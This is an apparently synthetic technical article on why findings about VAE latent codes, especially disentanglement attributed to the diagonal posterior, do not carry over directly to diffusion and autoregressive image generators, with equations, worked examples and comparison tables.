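# Why findings about VAE latent codes do not carry over directly to diffusion and autoregressive image models

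## How VAEs, diffusion models and autoregressive models make an image

An image generator is a neural network that learns from many pictures and then produces new ones of the same general kind. A variational autoencoder (VAE) compresses a picture into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the picture from that list. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps. An autoregressive model builds a picture piece by piece, with each new piece depending on the ones before it.

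Interpretability researchers try to work out what the numbers inside a trained network represent. Much of their early work on image generators used VAEs, because a researcher can change one number in a list of, say, ten, rebuild the image and see what changed. Most of today's generators are diffusion or autoregressive models, and Lu (2026), in a textbook on generative models, describes diffusion as the force behind the current state of the art. Whether findings about VAEs apply to these models depends on how each family works.

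### Variational autoencoders

*Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) builds the VAE from two networks that train together. The encoder takes an image $x$ and outputs a mean $\mu_j$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_j$ for each coordinate $j$ of the latent code $z$, which together describe a range of plausible codes for the image. During training, the VAE samples one code from that range, $z_j = \mu_j + \sigma_j \epsilon_j$, where $\epsilon_j$ is standard normal noise. The decoder then turns $z$ back into an image (strictly, a probability distribution over images).

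The third component of a VAE is the prior $p(z)$, the distribution assumed for codes before seeing an image. It is usually a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1 in every coordinate and no learned parameters. Generating a new image doesn't require the encoder; one draws $z$ from the prior and runs the decoder once.

Ideally, training would raise $\log p(x)$, the log of the probability that the model assigns to each real image. Computing that probability means adding up the contributions of every possible code, which is out of reach when the decoder is a neural network. Training therefore maximises a quantity that never exceeds it:

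$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\big[\log p(x|z)\big] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

Here $q(z|x)$ is the encoder's distribution over codes and $p(x|z)$ is the decoder's distribution over images. The left-hand term, the reconstruction term, measures how probable the original image is under the decoder when the code is drawn from the encoder's distribution for that image. If the decoder's noise is Gaussian with a fixed variance, this term penalises the squared error over the pixels. The KL term measures how far the encoder's distribution for the image is from the prior. *Demystifying Variational Diffusion Models* (De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker, 2024) derives step by step that the gap between $\mathcal{L}(x)$ and $\log p(x)$ is exactly the mismatch between the encoder's distribution and the true distribution of codes given the image, so bringing the two closer tightens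 the bound.

The KL term has a simple closed form under the assumption that Kingma and Welling made in their worked example, a diagonal posterior. That means the encoder outputs a separate variance for each coordinate and no correlations between coordinates. The term is then a sum of separate charges:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j \big(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - 1 - \log \sigma_j^2\big)$$

A coordinate with $\mu_j = 0$ and $\sigma_j = 1$ for every image adds nothing to the KL term, but it carries no information about the image because its value is pure noise. If the encoder instead outputs a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.1 for some image, that coordinate adds about 3.8 nats to the KL term (one nat is about 1.44 bits). This lowers the total loss only if the coordinate improves the reconstruction term by more than that. The beta-VAE multiplies the whole KL term by a factor beta,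 usually above 1, which increases the penalty on every coordinate.

### Diffusion models

A diffusion model also has a way of turning an image into something else and a way of turning it back, but only the way back involves a learned network. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, gave the version that most later work builds on. The way out is a fixed noising rule:

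$$x_t = a_t\,x_0 + s_t\,e$$

$x_0$ is the clean image, $e$ is standard normal noise of the same size as the image, and $x_t$ is the noisy state at step $t$. The scalars $a_t$ and $s_t$ follow a schedule in which $a_t$ falls from 1 towards 0 and $s_t$ rises as $t$ goes from 0 to $T$. Ho and colleagues used $T = 1000$, and with their schedule $a_T$ is about 0.006, so the last state, $x_T$, contains the clean image at about 0.6% of its original strength and is practically noise.

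The ratio $a_t^2/s_t^2$ is the signal-to-noise ratio at step $t$. In *Variational Diffusion Models*, Kingma, Salimans and colleagues (2021) let training adjust the schedule, but the schedule is still the same for every image, and the noising does not depend on what a picture contains. Flow matching, a close relative of diffusion, follows the same rule with $a_t = 1 - t$ and $s_t = t$ for $t$ between 0 and 1, as *Connective Viewpoints of Signal-to-Noise Diffusion Models* (2024) explains.

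The learned part is the denoiser. It receives $x_t$ and the step number $t$ and outputs an estimate $\hat{e}$ of the noise in $x_t$. Training is a short loop: take a real image, pick a random $t$, add noise by the rule, and adjust the network to reduce the squared difference between $e$ and $\hat{e}$. An estimate of the noise is also an estimate of the clean image, because the noising rule can be solved for $x_0$:

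$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t - s_t\,\hat{e}}{a_t}$$

The denoiser is often a U-Net, a network whose layers first shrink the image and then enlarge it, so the output is the same size as the input.

One might hope to generate a picture in a single jump, by feeding in pure noise and reading off $\hat{x}_0$. The result is a blur. Training on squared error pushes the denoiser towards the average of all the images that could have led to $x_t$, and at high noise nearly any image could have. Generation therefore goes in small steps:

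1. Draw the starting noise $x_T$ from a standard normal distribution.
2. Give $x_t$ and $t$ to the denoiser and obtain $\hat{e}$.
3. Compute the next, slightly cleaner state, where $r_t = a_t/a_{t-1}$, $n$ is fresh noise and $c_t$ is a small fixed constant:

$$x_{t-1} = \frac{1}{r_t}\left(x_t - \frac{1 - r_t^2}{s_t}\,\hat{e}\right) + c_t\,n$$

4. Repeat from step 2 until $t = 1$, leaving out the fresh noise on the final pass.

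When a diffusion model generates an image in a thousand steps, the result depends on the starting noise $x_T$ and on 999 further draws of noise. Later samplers take far fewer steps and add no fresh noise, so $x_T$ alone determines the image for a fixed model and settings.

Mathematically, a diffusion model is a kind of VAE. Croitoru, Hondru and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models in Vision*, describe it as a special case in which adding noise serves as the encoder and removing it serves as the decoder. De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker present it as a VAE with a hierarchy of codes, and Ho and colleagues call $x_1, \dots, x_T$ latents. Findings about VAE codes still do not carry over directly, because these latents are as large as the image and the encoder is fixed, so training does not affect what they contain. The usual training loss also departs from the VAE-style bound. Ho and colleagues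 got their best images after dropping the weights that the bound assigns to the different steps. On CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs, this change improved the FID score, a measure of image quality on which lower is better, from 13.51 to 3.17.

### Autoregressive models

Autoregression rests on the chain rule of probability. Cut an image into units $y_1, \dots, y_N$ and put them in some order. Then

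$$p(y_1, \dots, y_N) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} p(y_i \mid y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

This identity holds for any set of units in any order and requires no assumptions about images. The network learns to approximate the factors on the right. Given the units so far, it outputs a probability for each possible value of the next one, and training raises the probability of the value that actually comes next. To generate an image, one draws $y_1$, feeds it back in, draws $y_2$, and continues to the last unit. Randomness enters with each draw, and nothing corresponds to the $z$ or $x_T$ that the other models draw at the start.

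Autoregressive image models differ in the unit they predict. The early PixelRNN and PixelCNN predicted pixels, which is slow because a 256 by 256 image has 65,536 of them. The blog essay *Generative modelling in latent space* traces the solution to VQ-VAE. Its encoder turns the image into a coarser grid of vectors, and the model then replaces each vector with its nearest match in a learned list called the codebook. The match's position in the codebook is a token, and the autoregressive model predicts tokens in raster order, left to right and top to bottom. A later model, VQGAN, increased the reduction along each side of the image from 4-fold to 16-fold.

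Raster order can put a token sixteen places after the one directly above it in the image. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, objected that such an arbitrary ordering ignores much of the grid's structure. Next-scale prediction avoids this by predicting a whole map of tokens at each step. The model first predicts a tiny map that covers the entire image, then a finer map given the tiny one, and so on, sampling all the tokens in each map at once. The chain rule still applies, but to the sequence of maps instead of individual tokens.

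### Compressing the image first

VQ-VAE's two-stage design is now used well beyond autoregressive models. According to *Generative modelling in latent space*, most contemporary generators of images, sound and video work this way. Engineers train an autoencoder, freeze it, and then train a diffusion or autoregressive model on the encoder's output. The frozen decoder turns what that model generates into pixels. This saves computation, because most of the information in a digital picture is detail that nobody can see, and a generator that works on pixels uses much of its capacity on that detail. Rombach and colleagues estimated that training the strongest pixel-based diffusion models of the time would take 150 to 1,000 days on a single V100 graphics processor, and their two-stage design became the basis of Stable Diffusion. One variant of their autoencoder has a slight KL term, so practitioners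 commonly call it "the VAE", but its encoder produces a grid laid out like the image, whereas the VAEs that interpretability researchers studied usually produced a single short vector.

### How much each generator works on

In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) used 64 × 64 pixel images and a code of 10 numbers, which they describe as standard choices. Stable Diffusion v1-1 reduces each side of an image 8-fold and uses 4 channels, so a 512 × 512 image becomes a state of 64 × 64 × 4 values (CompVis, *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*). The other entries below follow from the designs above.

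| Model | Values in the image | What the generator works on | Size | Image values per entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy VAE | 64 × 64, one channel = 4,096 | one vector | 10 numbers | about 410 |
| Diffusion on pixels | 256 × 256 × 3 = 196,608 | a noisy state | 196,608 numbers | 1 |
| Stable Diffusion v1 | 512 × 512 × 3 = 786,432 | a noisy state, 64 × 64 × 4 | 16,384 numbers | 48 |
| Raster tokens, 16-fold reduction | 256 × 256 × 3 = 196,608 | a sequence, 16 × 16 | 256 tokens | 768 |

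A state in Stable Diffusion has more than 1,600 times as many entries as the toy code, and each sampling step produces a new state. CompVis evaluated the model with 50 steps, which comes to about 800,000 numbers for one image. People could change the toy code's ten numbers one at a time and watch the result, but nobody can do that with 800,000.

By the measure in the last column, the token sequence looks more compressed than the toy VAE's $z$, but it still has 256 entries, each tied to a place in the image, and the model has the full sequence only once the image is finished. Each token is also chosen from a finite list, while a coordinate of $z$ can take any real value, so the number of entries alone does not determine how much information gets through.

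### The pictures behind the VAE findings

The data changed along with the models. Researchers made most of their findings about VAE codes on small synthetic datasets, which they had built so that the factors behind each image were known. *dSprites*, by Matthey, Higgins and colleagues (2017), contains 737,280 images of a white shape on a black background, one for each combination of 3 shapes, 6 sizes, 40 orientations and 32 positions along each axis. Its makers intended it as a unit test for disentanglement, the property that each latent coordinate controls one factor of the image, such as position or size. Burgess and Kim's *3D Shapes Dataset* (2018) contains 480,000 colour images of an object in a room, covering every combination of floor colour, wall colour, object colour, size, shape and viewing angle.

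Twenty bits are enough to number every image in either set, so ten coordinates are more than enough. Unlike these sets, no collection of photographs comes with a complete list of five or six independent causes, each spread evenly over its range. Locatello and colleagues, who trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets of this sort, acknowledged that they had considered only a toy scenario. In one variant, they placed the dSprites shapes on random patches of Munch's painting *The Scream*, and the reconstructions lost the shape, which hints at how narrow the scenario is.

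When a VAE finding fails to reappear in Stable Diffusion, the lack of a ten-number code is only one possible reason. The images, the training loss, the number of steps and the routes by which information reaches the output also differ. For each finding about VAE codes, the question is therefore which feature of the setup produced it and whether anything inside a diffusion or autoregressive model shares that feature.

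## What makes a latent code a bottleneck

The word "bottleneck" covers six properties of a VAE's latent code. In a VAE with a ten-number code, the code has few dimensions, carries a limited amount of information, and is the only route from the encoder to the picture. It also comes from a trained encoder, the training loss depends on each of its coordinates individually, and the decoder reads it once. Small VAEs have all six properties, so an experiment on one such model cannot show which of them produced the result. Other generators have only some of these properties, which makes it possible to study their effects separately.

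### Dimension and rate

A variable $z$ has low dimension if it consists of fewer numbers than the image $x$, $\dim(z) < \dim(x)$. *A Review of Change of Variable Formulas for Generative Modeling* (2023) equates this inequality with an information bottleneck. But the inequality alone does not limit how much information $z$ can hold, because a real number has unlimited digits. For example, alternating the digits of 0.314 and 0.271 stores both in the single number 0.321741, and taking every second digit recovers each original. The same method works for any number of pixel values.

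Neural networks can do something similar with a curve. *Deep Generative Models* (2025) defines a curve as space-filling to within $\epsilon$ if every point of a set lies within $\epsilon$ of it. A single number, the position along such a curve, can therefore locate any point in a high-dimensional space to any desired precision. *High-Dimensional Distribution Generation Through Deep Neural Networks* (2021) proves that a network can turn one uniformly distributed number into an arbitrarily close approximation of any high-dimensional histogram distribution, but *Size-Noise Tradeoffs in Generative Networks* (2018) shows that such an increase in dimension can require a large, complicated network. In practice, finite precision and encoder noise also limit what one number can hold, though *Generative modelling in latent space* most emphasizes the bias of trained networks towards simple functions.

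The rate measures the information itself. It is the mutual information between image and code,

$$I(x;z) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{q(z|x)}{q(z)}\right],$$

where $q(z)$ is the average of the encoder's distributions over all images. That average is hard to compute, but the VAE's KL term gives a bound without it. Insert $q(z)$ above and below the line in the KL term, and the expected KL term splits in two, as *Exact Rate-Distortion in Autoencoders via Echo Noise* (2019) sets out:

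$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z))\big] = I(x;z) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q(z)\,\|\,p(z))$$

The last term is never negative, so $I(x;z)$ is at most the expected KL term. The bound can be loose. If an encoder gave a coordinate a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.1 for every image, that coordinate would add 3.8 nats to the KL term but carry no information about the image.

Alemi, Poole and colleagues (2017), in *Fixing a Broken ELBO*, add a bound from below. If $H$ is the entropy of the data, $D$ the average reconstruction cost and $R$ the expected KL term, then

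$$H - D \le I(x;z) \le R.$$

To reconstruct images well, a VAE must therefore carry information about them in its code, which the KL term penalizes. Beta sets the weight of this penalty relative to the reconstruction error, so raising it pushes the VAE towards putting less information in the code (a lower rate) and producing worse reconstructions.

A latent code can have many dimensions and still have a limited rate. For example, the noisy state near the start of diffusion sampling has as many numbers as the image, but almost no information about any image gets through the noise.

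### Paths, encoders, axes and readings

A variable is a sole path if, once its value is fixed, only independent noise on each pixel can still change the picture. The noise must be independent because otherwise the decoder could compose a whole picture from its own random draws. This is why, as Alemi and colleagues point out, a VAE with a PixelCNN decoder can ignore $z$ and still fit the data well. A sole path need not be narrow. For example, a layer that only copies its input is a sole path.

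An encoder is learned if training adjusts how it maps images to values of the latent variable. A VAE's encoder is learned, since training to minimize the loss determines what information goes into the code. Diffusion's noising rule is fixed, so it isn't a learned encoder. An image classifier, by contrast, has a learned encoder but no decoder that builds an image from the encoder's output.

Privileged axes are harder to define. Suppose we rotate the space of codes, replacing $z$ with $Qz$ for some rotation $Q$, and let the decoder undo the rotation before doing anything else. If the training loss is the same for every $Q$, the axes are arbitrary, and there is no reason to expect coordinate 3 to mean anything by itself. Rotation leaves the standard normal prior of a standard VAE unchanged, but it can turn a diagonal posterior into one that is not diagonal. For example, rotating two coordinates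 with variances 0.01 and 1 by 45 degrees gives both a variance of 0.505 and introduces a covariance of magnitude 0.495, which a diagonal posterior cannot express. (If the two variances were equal, the rotation would introduce no covariance.) Pixels also have privileged axes, but for an unrelated reason, which is that a convolutional network relies on which values are adjacent.

Finally, a decoder reads a variable once if it produces the whole image from one value of that variable in a single run. Each image then has one code, so "change the code" has only one meaning. This property is separate from low dimension. A one-pass generator could have it with an input larger than the image, while a denoiser given a ten-number code at every step would lack it.

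### Four hard cases

A normalizing flow is a generator made entirely of invertible layers. It turns a draw from a normal distribution into an image, and running it backwards recovers the code of any image. Invertibility forces the input and output to have the same dimension, as *Normalizing Flows Across Dimensions* (2020) explains. Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues (2024) note in *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* that the decoder uniquely determines the encoder, so training one trains the other. The code is learned and the image is generated from it alone, but the code isn't compressed, because it determines the image exactly. Its axes are normally arbitrary, although *Principal Manifold Flows* (2022) describes a variant that aligns them with the main directions of variation. If a VAE finding also appears in an ordinary flow, compression can't be necessary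 for it.

Standard generative adversarial networks (GANs) lack different properties, namely an encoder and a KL term. A generator turns a random vector, commonly of about 512 numbers, into an image, while a second network tries to tell the result from real photographs. *Reflections on Disentanglement and the Latent Space* (Schaerf, 2024) says that the vector has low dimension, that the generator processes it in one pass, and that it determines the image apart from some small randomness in certain models. People have found directions in GAN latent spaces that match attributes such as age or expression, so meaningful directions need neither an encoder nor a KL term. *LatentGandr* (2026) contrasts this with diffusion models, where it finds no clearly defined semantic axes. The directions in GANs are not privileged axes, however. In one common method that Schaerf describes, researchers label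 generated images by an attribute, fit a boundary between the two groups of codes, and move at right angles to it, in a direction that usually mixes many coordinates.

Deep hierarchical VAEs show how poorly a latent code's dimension can indicate its rate. They split the code into many layers, from a few coarse latents to many fine ones. The number of latent values in each layer is its number of channels times the square of its side length, as *Unveiling Secrets of Brain Function With Generative Modeling* (2024) works out for a similar model. Child (2020), in *Very Deep VAEs Generalize Autoregressive Models and Can Outperform Them on Images*, used 16 channels per layer. *Efficient-VDVAE* (Hazami, Mama and Thurairatnam, 2022) lists the layers of Child's CIFAR-10 model, which total 412,432 latent values for an image of 3,072 pixel values.

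The rate is still limited. Child's model had a total loss, the KL term plus the reconstruction term, of at most 2.87 bits per pixel value, or about 8,800 bits per image. The reconstruction term can't be negative for discrete pixels, so the latents carry at most about 8,800 bits per image on average, or about 0.02 bits per latent value. The raw image has 24,576 bits.

Most of these latents carry almost no information. On photographs of faces, Hazami and colleagues replaced the least informative 95% with draws from the prior, and the total loss stayed at 2.17 bits per pixel value. If the same share held on CIFAR-10, about 20,600 latent values would remain active, still nearly seven times the number of pixel values. No single layer carries all the information either. Child found that the coarse layers of the face model, which contain under 1% of the latents, almost entirely determined the global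 features, while the rest filled in detail.

When people call part of a denoiser's interior a bottleneck, they usually mean the middle layer of a U-Net. Schaerf reports that in Stable Diffusion this layer, the h-space, typically has 1,280 channels on an 8 × 8 grid. It has fewer positions than the noisy state that the denoiser takes as input (64 versus 4,096), but five times as many values (81,920 versus 16,384). Information can also bypass the layer through skip connections, which carry activations from the first half of the network directly to the second. Experiments are needed to determine how much information takes each route. The layer's values are also recomputed at each step, so generating an image in 50 steps involves about 4.1 million of them.

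The table compares these cases with plain diffusion and plain autoregression. Here, "plain" means that the model works directly on pixels, without a first-stage autoencoder or an added latent code.

| Variable | Low dimension | Limited rate | Sole path | Learned encoder | Privileged axes | Read once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small VAE: code | Yes | Yes, by the KL term | Yes | Yes | Yes, from the diagonal posterior | Yes |
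| Normalizing flow: code | No | No | Yes | Yes, the decoder's inverse | Normally no | Yes |
| GAN: input vector | Yes | No charge | Yes, or nearly | No | No | Yes |
| Deep hierarchical VAE: all latents | No | Yes, by the KL term | Yes, jointly | Yes | Yes, within each layer | Yes, in one pass |
| U-Net: middle layer at one step | Fewer positions, but not always fewer values | No charge | No | Learned, but from a noisy state | None from the loss | No |
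| Plain diffusion: noisy state | No | Yes at high noise, by the schedule | Only if the sampler adds no fresh noise | No | Pixel grid only | No |
| Plain autoregression: pixel sequence | No | No | Trivially, since it is the image | No | Pixel grid only | No |

The last row rests on Child's proof that an autoregressive model over $N$ units is equivalent to an $N$-layer hierarchical VAE whose encoder copies the units out in order. Nothing in that encoder is learned, and the "code" contains all the information in the image. One could look for a code in the network's activations instead. *The Latent Space* (2026), a survey, notes that next-token prediction shapes these activations in autoregressive language models, with no explicit constraint on their geometry. Autoregressive image models have the same training objective.

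Plain diffusion is formally a hierarchical VAE too. But De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker point out that its latents become less informative about what the image shows as they get further from the pixels, while those in other hierarchical VAEs become more informative.

### What people expect of a latent space

The nearest published analysis comes from Schaerf (2025), in *The Evolving Nature of Latent Spaces*, which starts from how people use latent spaces. Schaerf names four things that the usual picture of a latent space takes for granted:

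- Density: every point that belongs to the space's distribution decodes into an image like those in the training data.
- Smoothness: small moves from a point that gives such an image yield similar images, also like the training data.
- Organization: points lie closer together when people see the images as more alike, and points in between give mixtures.
- Relevance: a change in the space produces a notable change in the output.

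Schaerf then considers several possible latent spaces in a diffusion model, including the starting noise, the text embedding, the compressed image and the inner layers, and finds that none meets all four expectations. The text embedding, for example, is fairly dense and smooth, yet the point halfway between the embeddings for a dog and for an astronomer on a horse produced an image of a room's interior. Schaerf supports the scores with example images rather than measurements over many samples, so the scores are better treated as suggestions for what to investigate than as results.

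Some of the behaviours on Schaerf's list of how a space behaves are connected to the six properties, which describe how a model is built. Relevance in its strongest form, where one representation determines the entire output, is close to the sole path property. Density depends on the gap term in the rate bound. If $q(z)$ leaves regions empty that the prior $p(z)$ covers, a draw from the prior can land where the decoder has had no training, which De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker discuss as the hole problem. Diffusion avoids this problem because its noising rule makes the distribution of final states match the prior. Its starting noise is therefore dense, though it is not a compact code, and Schaerf scores it as dense but not organized. Smoothness and organization don't follow directly from any of the six properties and need a causal explanation.

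### The argument and its weak point

The case against carrying VAE findings straight over to newer generators has three premises:

1. Each finding about VAE codes depends on some of the six properties.
2. No single variable in a plain diffusion or autoregressive model has all six.
3. A finding transfers reliably only to variables that have the properties that caused it.

So we can't assume that a VAE finding holds for a newer model. The table supports the second premise, but the first needs separate evidence for each finding. Some findings may need only one property, and those could transfer widely.

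The third premise is the easiest to challenge, because the same behaviour can have another cause, most obviously the data. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues review studies that put the intrinsic dimension of image datasets, roughly the number of ways in which the images vary, orders of magnitude below the number of pixels. They also argue that models able to learn this low-dimensional structure, including diffusion models, tend to work better in practice. A VAE and a diffusion model trained on the same faces might both learn to represent age and pose separately because faces vary that way, rather than because of a bottleneck. Schaerf discusses a more general version of this explanation, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, according to which many large models converge on similar internal representations because they all learn the structure of reality. Schaerf disputes it, arguing that diffusion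 models have similar components but arrange them differently.

The objection is right that a model can lack a property of VAEs and still behave like one. GANs, for example, have meaningful directions without an encoder or a KL term. But the VAE result still isn't evidence about diffusion. Only an experiment on the denoiser can establish that age has its own direction there, though the VAE result may suggest where to look. The premise includes the word "reliably" for this reason.

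Experiments that change one property at a time could settle particular cases. One is to train VAEs on the same images with and without the suspected cause, for instance by replacing the diagonal posterior with one that allows correlations, and check whether the behaviour disappears. Changing the encoder or the number of dimensions usually changes the rate too, but this can be controlled with a penalty Alemi and colleagues use to hold the expected KL term at a chosen value. The converse experiment is to add the property to a diffusion model that lacks the behaviour. If the behaviour disappears from the VAE and appears in the diffusion model, the property is a cause in both. If the behaviour survives every such change to the VAE and also appears in plain diffusion models trained on the same images, the data are the better explanation, and the first premise fails for that finding.

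## Why single VAE latents line up with single factors of the image

A latent traversal changes one coordinate of a latent code, holds the others fixed and decodes the result at each step. In a VAE, the picture often changes in only one way. This is called disentanglement, and it is the best-known finding about VAE codes. *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius, 2019) shows a traversal in which one coordinate turns a face from side to side. The model, a beta-VAE, was trained on photographs of celebrities without pose labels.

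The evidence points to the diagonal posterior as the reason single VAE latents line up with single factors of the image. Most VAE builders adopted it because it was convenient to compute. Another explanation is the limited capacity of the code. Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018) argued that a network with little room in its code has to specialise in whichever factor reduces the reconstruction error most. If capacity were the whole cause, any sufficiently narrow layer in any generator might have meaningful coordinates.

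### Measuring the alignment

*A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) compares the usual disentanglement scores, all of which require the true factors behind each image.

- The mutual information gap (MIG) takes each factor, finds the two coordinates that carry the most information about it, and divides the difference between them by the factor's entropy. If a factor has an entropy of 2 bits, the best coordinate carries 1.5 bits about it and the runner-up carries 0.5, the gap is 0.5. The score is the average over factors.
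- DCI disentanglement trains a predictor of each factor from the code and records how much each coordinate contributes. A coordinate that helps to predict only one factor scores 1, and one that helps equally with all of them scores 0. The average gives more weight to the more useful coordinates.
- The SAP score predicts each factor from one coordinate at a time and takes the difference in accuracy between the best two coordinates.
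- The BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores use batches of images that share the value of one factor. They measure how often a simple classifier can tell from the codes which factor that was.

The scores do not always agree, and their scales differ so much that a model can get 0.97 on one and 0.07 on another. Comparing two results tells us little unless both use the same score.

Most of these scores are sensitive to rotation. If a code has a perfect MIG and we rotate two of its axes by 45 degrees, both coordinates will carry some information about both factors, typically in equal amounts. The gap for those factors then closes, even though the decoder can still rebuild every picture as well as before.

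### Why a narrow code has no preferred axes

Rolínek and colleagues prove that rotating the code, with the decoder undoing the rotation, changes neither $\log p(x)$ nor the lower bound $\mathcal{L}(x)$ that VAEs maximise. This holds for the standard normal prior, as long as the encoder can output the rotated distributions.

The same argument covers most of the properties that people mean by "bottleneck". A rotated code has the same number of dimensions, carries the same information $I(x;z)$, and is still the only path to the image. So no limit on dimension, rate or paths, however tight, can favour one set of axes over another.

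The diagonal posterior can, because some rotations produce correlations that it cannot express, and these rotations make the bound worse.

### Two pixels

We can calculate the size of this effect for images with only two pixels. Suppose the pixels are normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and their covariance is 0.9, so they usually brighten and darken together. Their shared brightness, $(x_1+x_2)/\sqrt{2}$, has variance 1.9, and their contrast, $(x_1-x_2)/\sqrt{2}$, has variance 0.1. These variances are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix.

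Now fit a VAE with two latents, a linear decoder $W$ and decoder noise of variance $\sigma^2 = 0.05$. Allen (2026), in *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation*, starts from the known solution to this problem. The best decoders are

$$W = V(\Lambda - \sigma^2 I)^{1/2}R,$$

where the columns of $V$ are the brightness and contrast directions, $\Lambda$ contains 1.9 and 0.1, and $R$ is any rotation. With no rotation the decoder is

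$$x_1 = 0.96\,z_1 + 0.16\,z_2 + \text{noise}, \qquad x_2 = 0.96\,z_1 - 0.16\,z_2 + \text{noise}.$$

The first latent controls brightness and the second controls contrast. Given an image, the inverse of the latents' covariance matrix, their precision, is

$$I + \frac{W^\top W}{\sigma^2} = \frac{\Lambda}{\sigma^2} = \begin{pmatrix} 38 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix is diagonal, so a diagonal posterior can match it exactly.

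Rotating the code by 45 degrees gives, up to signs,

$$x_1 = 0.79\,z_1 + 0.57\,z_2 + \text{noise}, \qquad x_2 = 0.57\,z_1 + 0.79\,z_2 + \text{noise}.$$

This decoder assigns every image the same probability as before, but the precision matrix is now

$$\begin{pmatrix} 20 & 18 \\ 18 & 20 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The best a diagonal posterior can do is to give each latent a precision of 20 and ignore the 18s. That loosens the bound on $\log p(x)$ by

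$$\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{20 \times 20}{38 \times 2} \approx 0.83 \text{ nats}$$

for every image. A rotation of only 10 degrees costs about 0.20 nats, so gradient descent has a slope to follow back to the aligned axes. Swapping the two latents or flipping a sign costs nothing, which is why nobody can predict which coordinate will end up with which factor.

How much a rotation of the latents raises the VAE's loss depends on the ratio of the eigenvalues of the pixel covariance matrix, which is 19 to 1 in this two-pixel example. If the pixels were uncorrelated, both eigenvalues would be 1 and no rotation would change the loss. The diagonal posterior therefore separates factors only if they differ in how strongly they affect the image.

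Allen trained linear VAEs of this kind with diagonal and with full posterior covariances. Both fitted the data, but only the diagonal VAEs aligned their latents with the independent components. The diagonal VAEs also took longer to train, because training had to reach one of a few acceptable orientations, while a full covariance allows any orientation.

### From two pixels to real decoders

A neural decoder isn't linear, but over short distances it is nearly so. Its Jacobian $J$ contains the rate at which each pixel changes with each latent, so column $c_j$ is the direction in which the image moves when coordinate $j$ changes a little. The encoder adds noise of variance $\sigma_j^2$ to coordinate $j$, and Rolínek and colleagues calculate how much this noise damages the reconstruction:

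$$\mathbb{E}\,\|J\varepsilon\|^2 = \sum_j \sigma_j^2\,\|c_j\|^2.$$

Less noise in the latents would cause less reconstruction error, but the KL term penalizes small variances. Holding that penalty constant fixes the product of the variances. The error is then lowest when the coordinates with longer columns in the decoder's Jacobian have smaller variances, and the error that remains depends only on the product of the column lengths.

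Rotating the latent space changes these lengths but not the area the columns span. For two columns, the area is the product of their lengths times the sine of the angle between them, so the product is smallest when they meet at a right angle. In the two-pixel example, the aligned columns have lengths 1.36 and 0.22, with a product of 0.30. After the rotation, both have length 0.97 and the product is 0.95. The same holds with more latents, and Rolínek and colleagues prove that every optimum of this simplified problem has orthogonal columns.

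The proof assumes that each latent coordinate is either precise or switched off and filled with noise. In the experiments, the KL term computed under this assumption stayed within 3% of its true value for at least 90% of the training time.

Orthogonal columns need not correspond to anything a person would name, but on simple images they often do. Moving a white square slightly to the right on a black background brightens pixels along its right edge and darkens them along its left edge, while enlarging it brightens pixels along both. These two changes are orthogonal because the contributions from the left and right edges cancel in their dot product. Horizontal and vertical movement are also orthogonal, since they affect different edges. But the two diagonal movements are orthogonal to each other too, and for a square all four movements change the image equally strongly. Local orthogonality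 can therefore separate size from position, but it doesn't determine which axes to use for position.

Allen replaces the approximation with an exact identity. For a decoder $d(z)$ with Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the best Gaussian posterior for an image $x$ has covariance $\Sigma_x$ with

$$\Sigma_x^{-1} = I + \frac{1}{\beta\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\big[J_z^\top J_z - (x-d(z))^\top H_z\big].$$

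The entries of $J_z^\top J_z$ are the dot products of the Jacobian's columns, so the matrix is diagonal exactly when the columns are orthogonal. $H_z$ contains the decoder's second derivatives, weighted by the reconstruction error. A diagonal posterior can equal the best posterior only if the right-hand side is diagonal. Otherwise the bound is loose, as it was for the rotated pixels.

The identity also indicates why alignment is unreliable. It constrains only an average over the codes that the encoder gives to one image, so departures from orthogonality at different codes can cancel each other, and the Jacobian term can cancel the second-derivative term. It does not constrain regions of latent space that no image's posterior reaches.

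Allen shows that a beta-VAE with noise variance $\sigma^2$ trains like an ordinary VAE with noise variance $\beta\sigma^2$. A higher beta therefore acts like more noise, which widens the posteriors and extends the pressure towards orthogonality over more of the latent space. On this account, a high beta helps single latents line up with single factors because it strengthens the effect of the diagonal posterior, and the lower rate is a side effect.

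### Removing the diagonal posterior

If the diagonal posterior is the cause, a VAE without it should lose the alignment and keep everything else. Rolínek and colleagues tested this on dSprites by letting the encoder output a full covariance matrix. They also trained a plain autoencoder, which has a narrow code but no noise or KL term. They scored disentanglement with a variant of MIG. Their measure of distance to orthogonality is 0 for a decoder with orthogonal columns and 1.86 for a random one.

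| Model on dSprites | KL term | Diagonal posterior | Disentanglement score | Distance to orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta-VAE | Yes | Yes | 0.33 ± 0.15 | 0.76 |
| VAE | Yes | Yes | 0.21 ± 0.10 | 1.08 |
| Beta-VAE, full covariance | Yes | No | 0.12 ± 0.06 | 1.73 |
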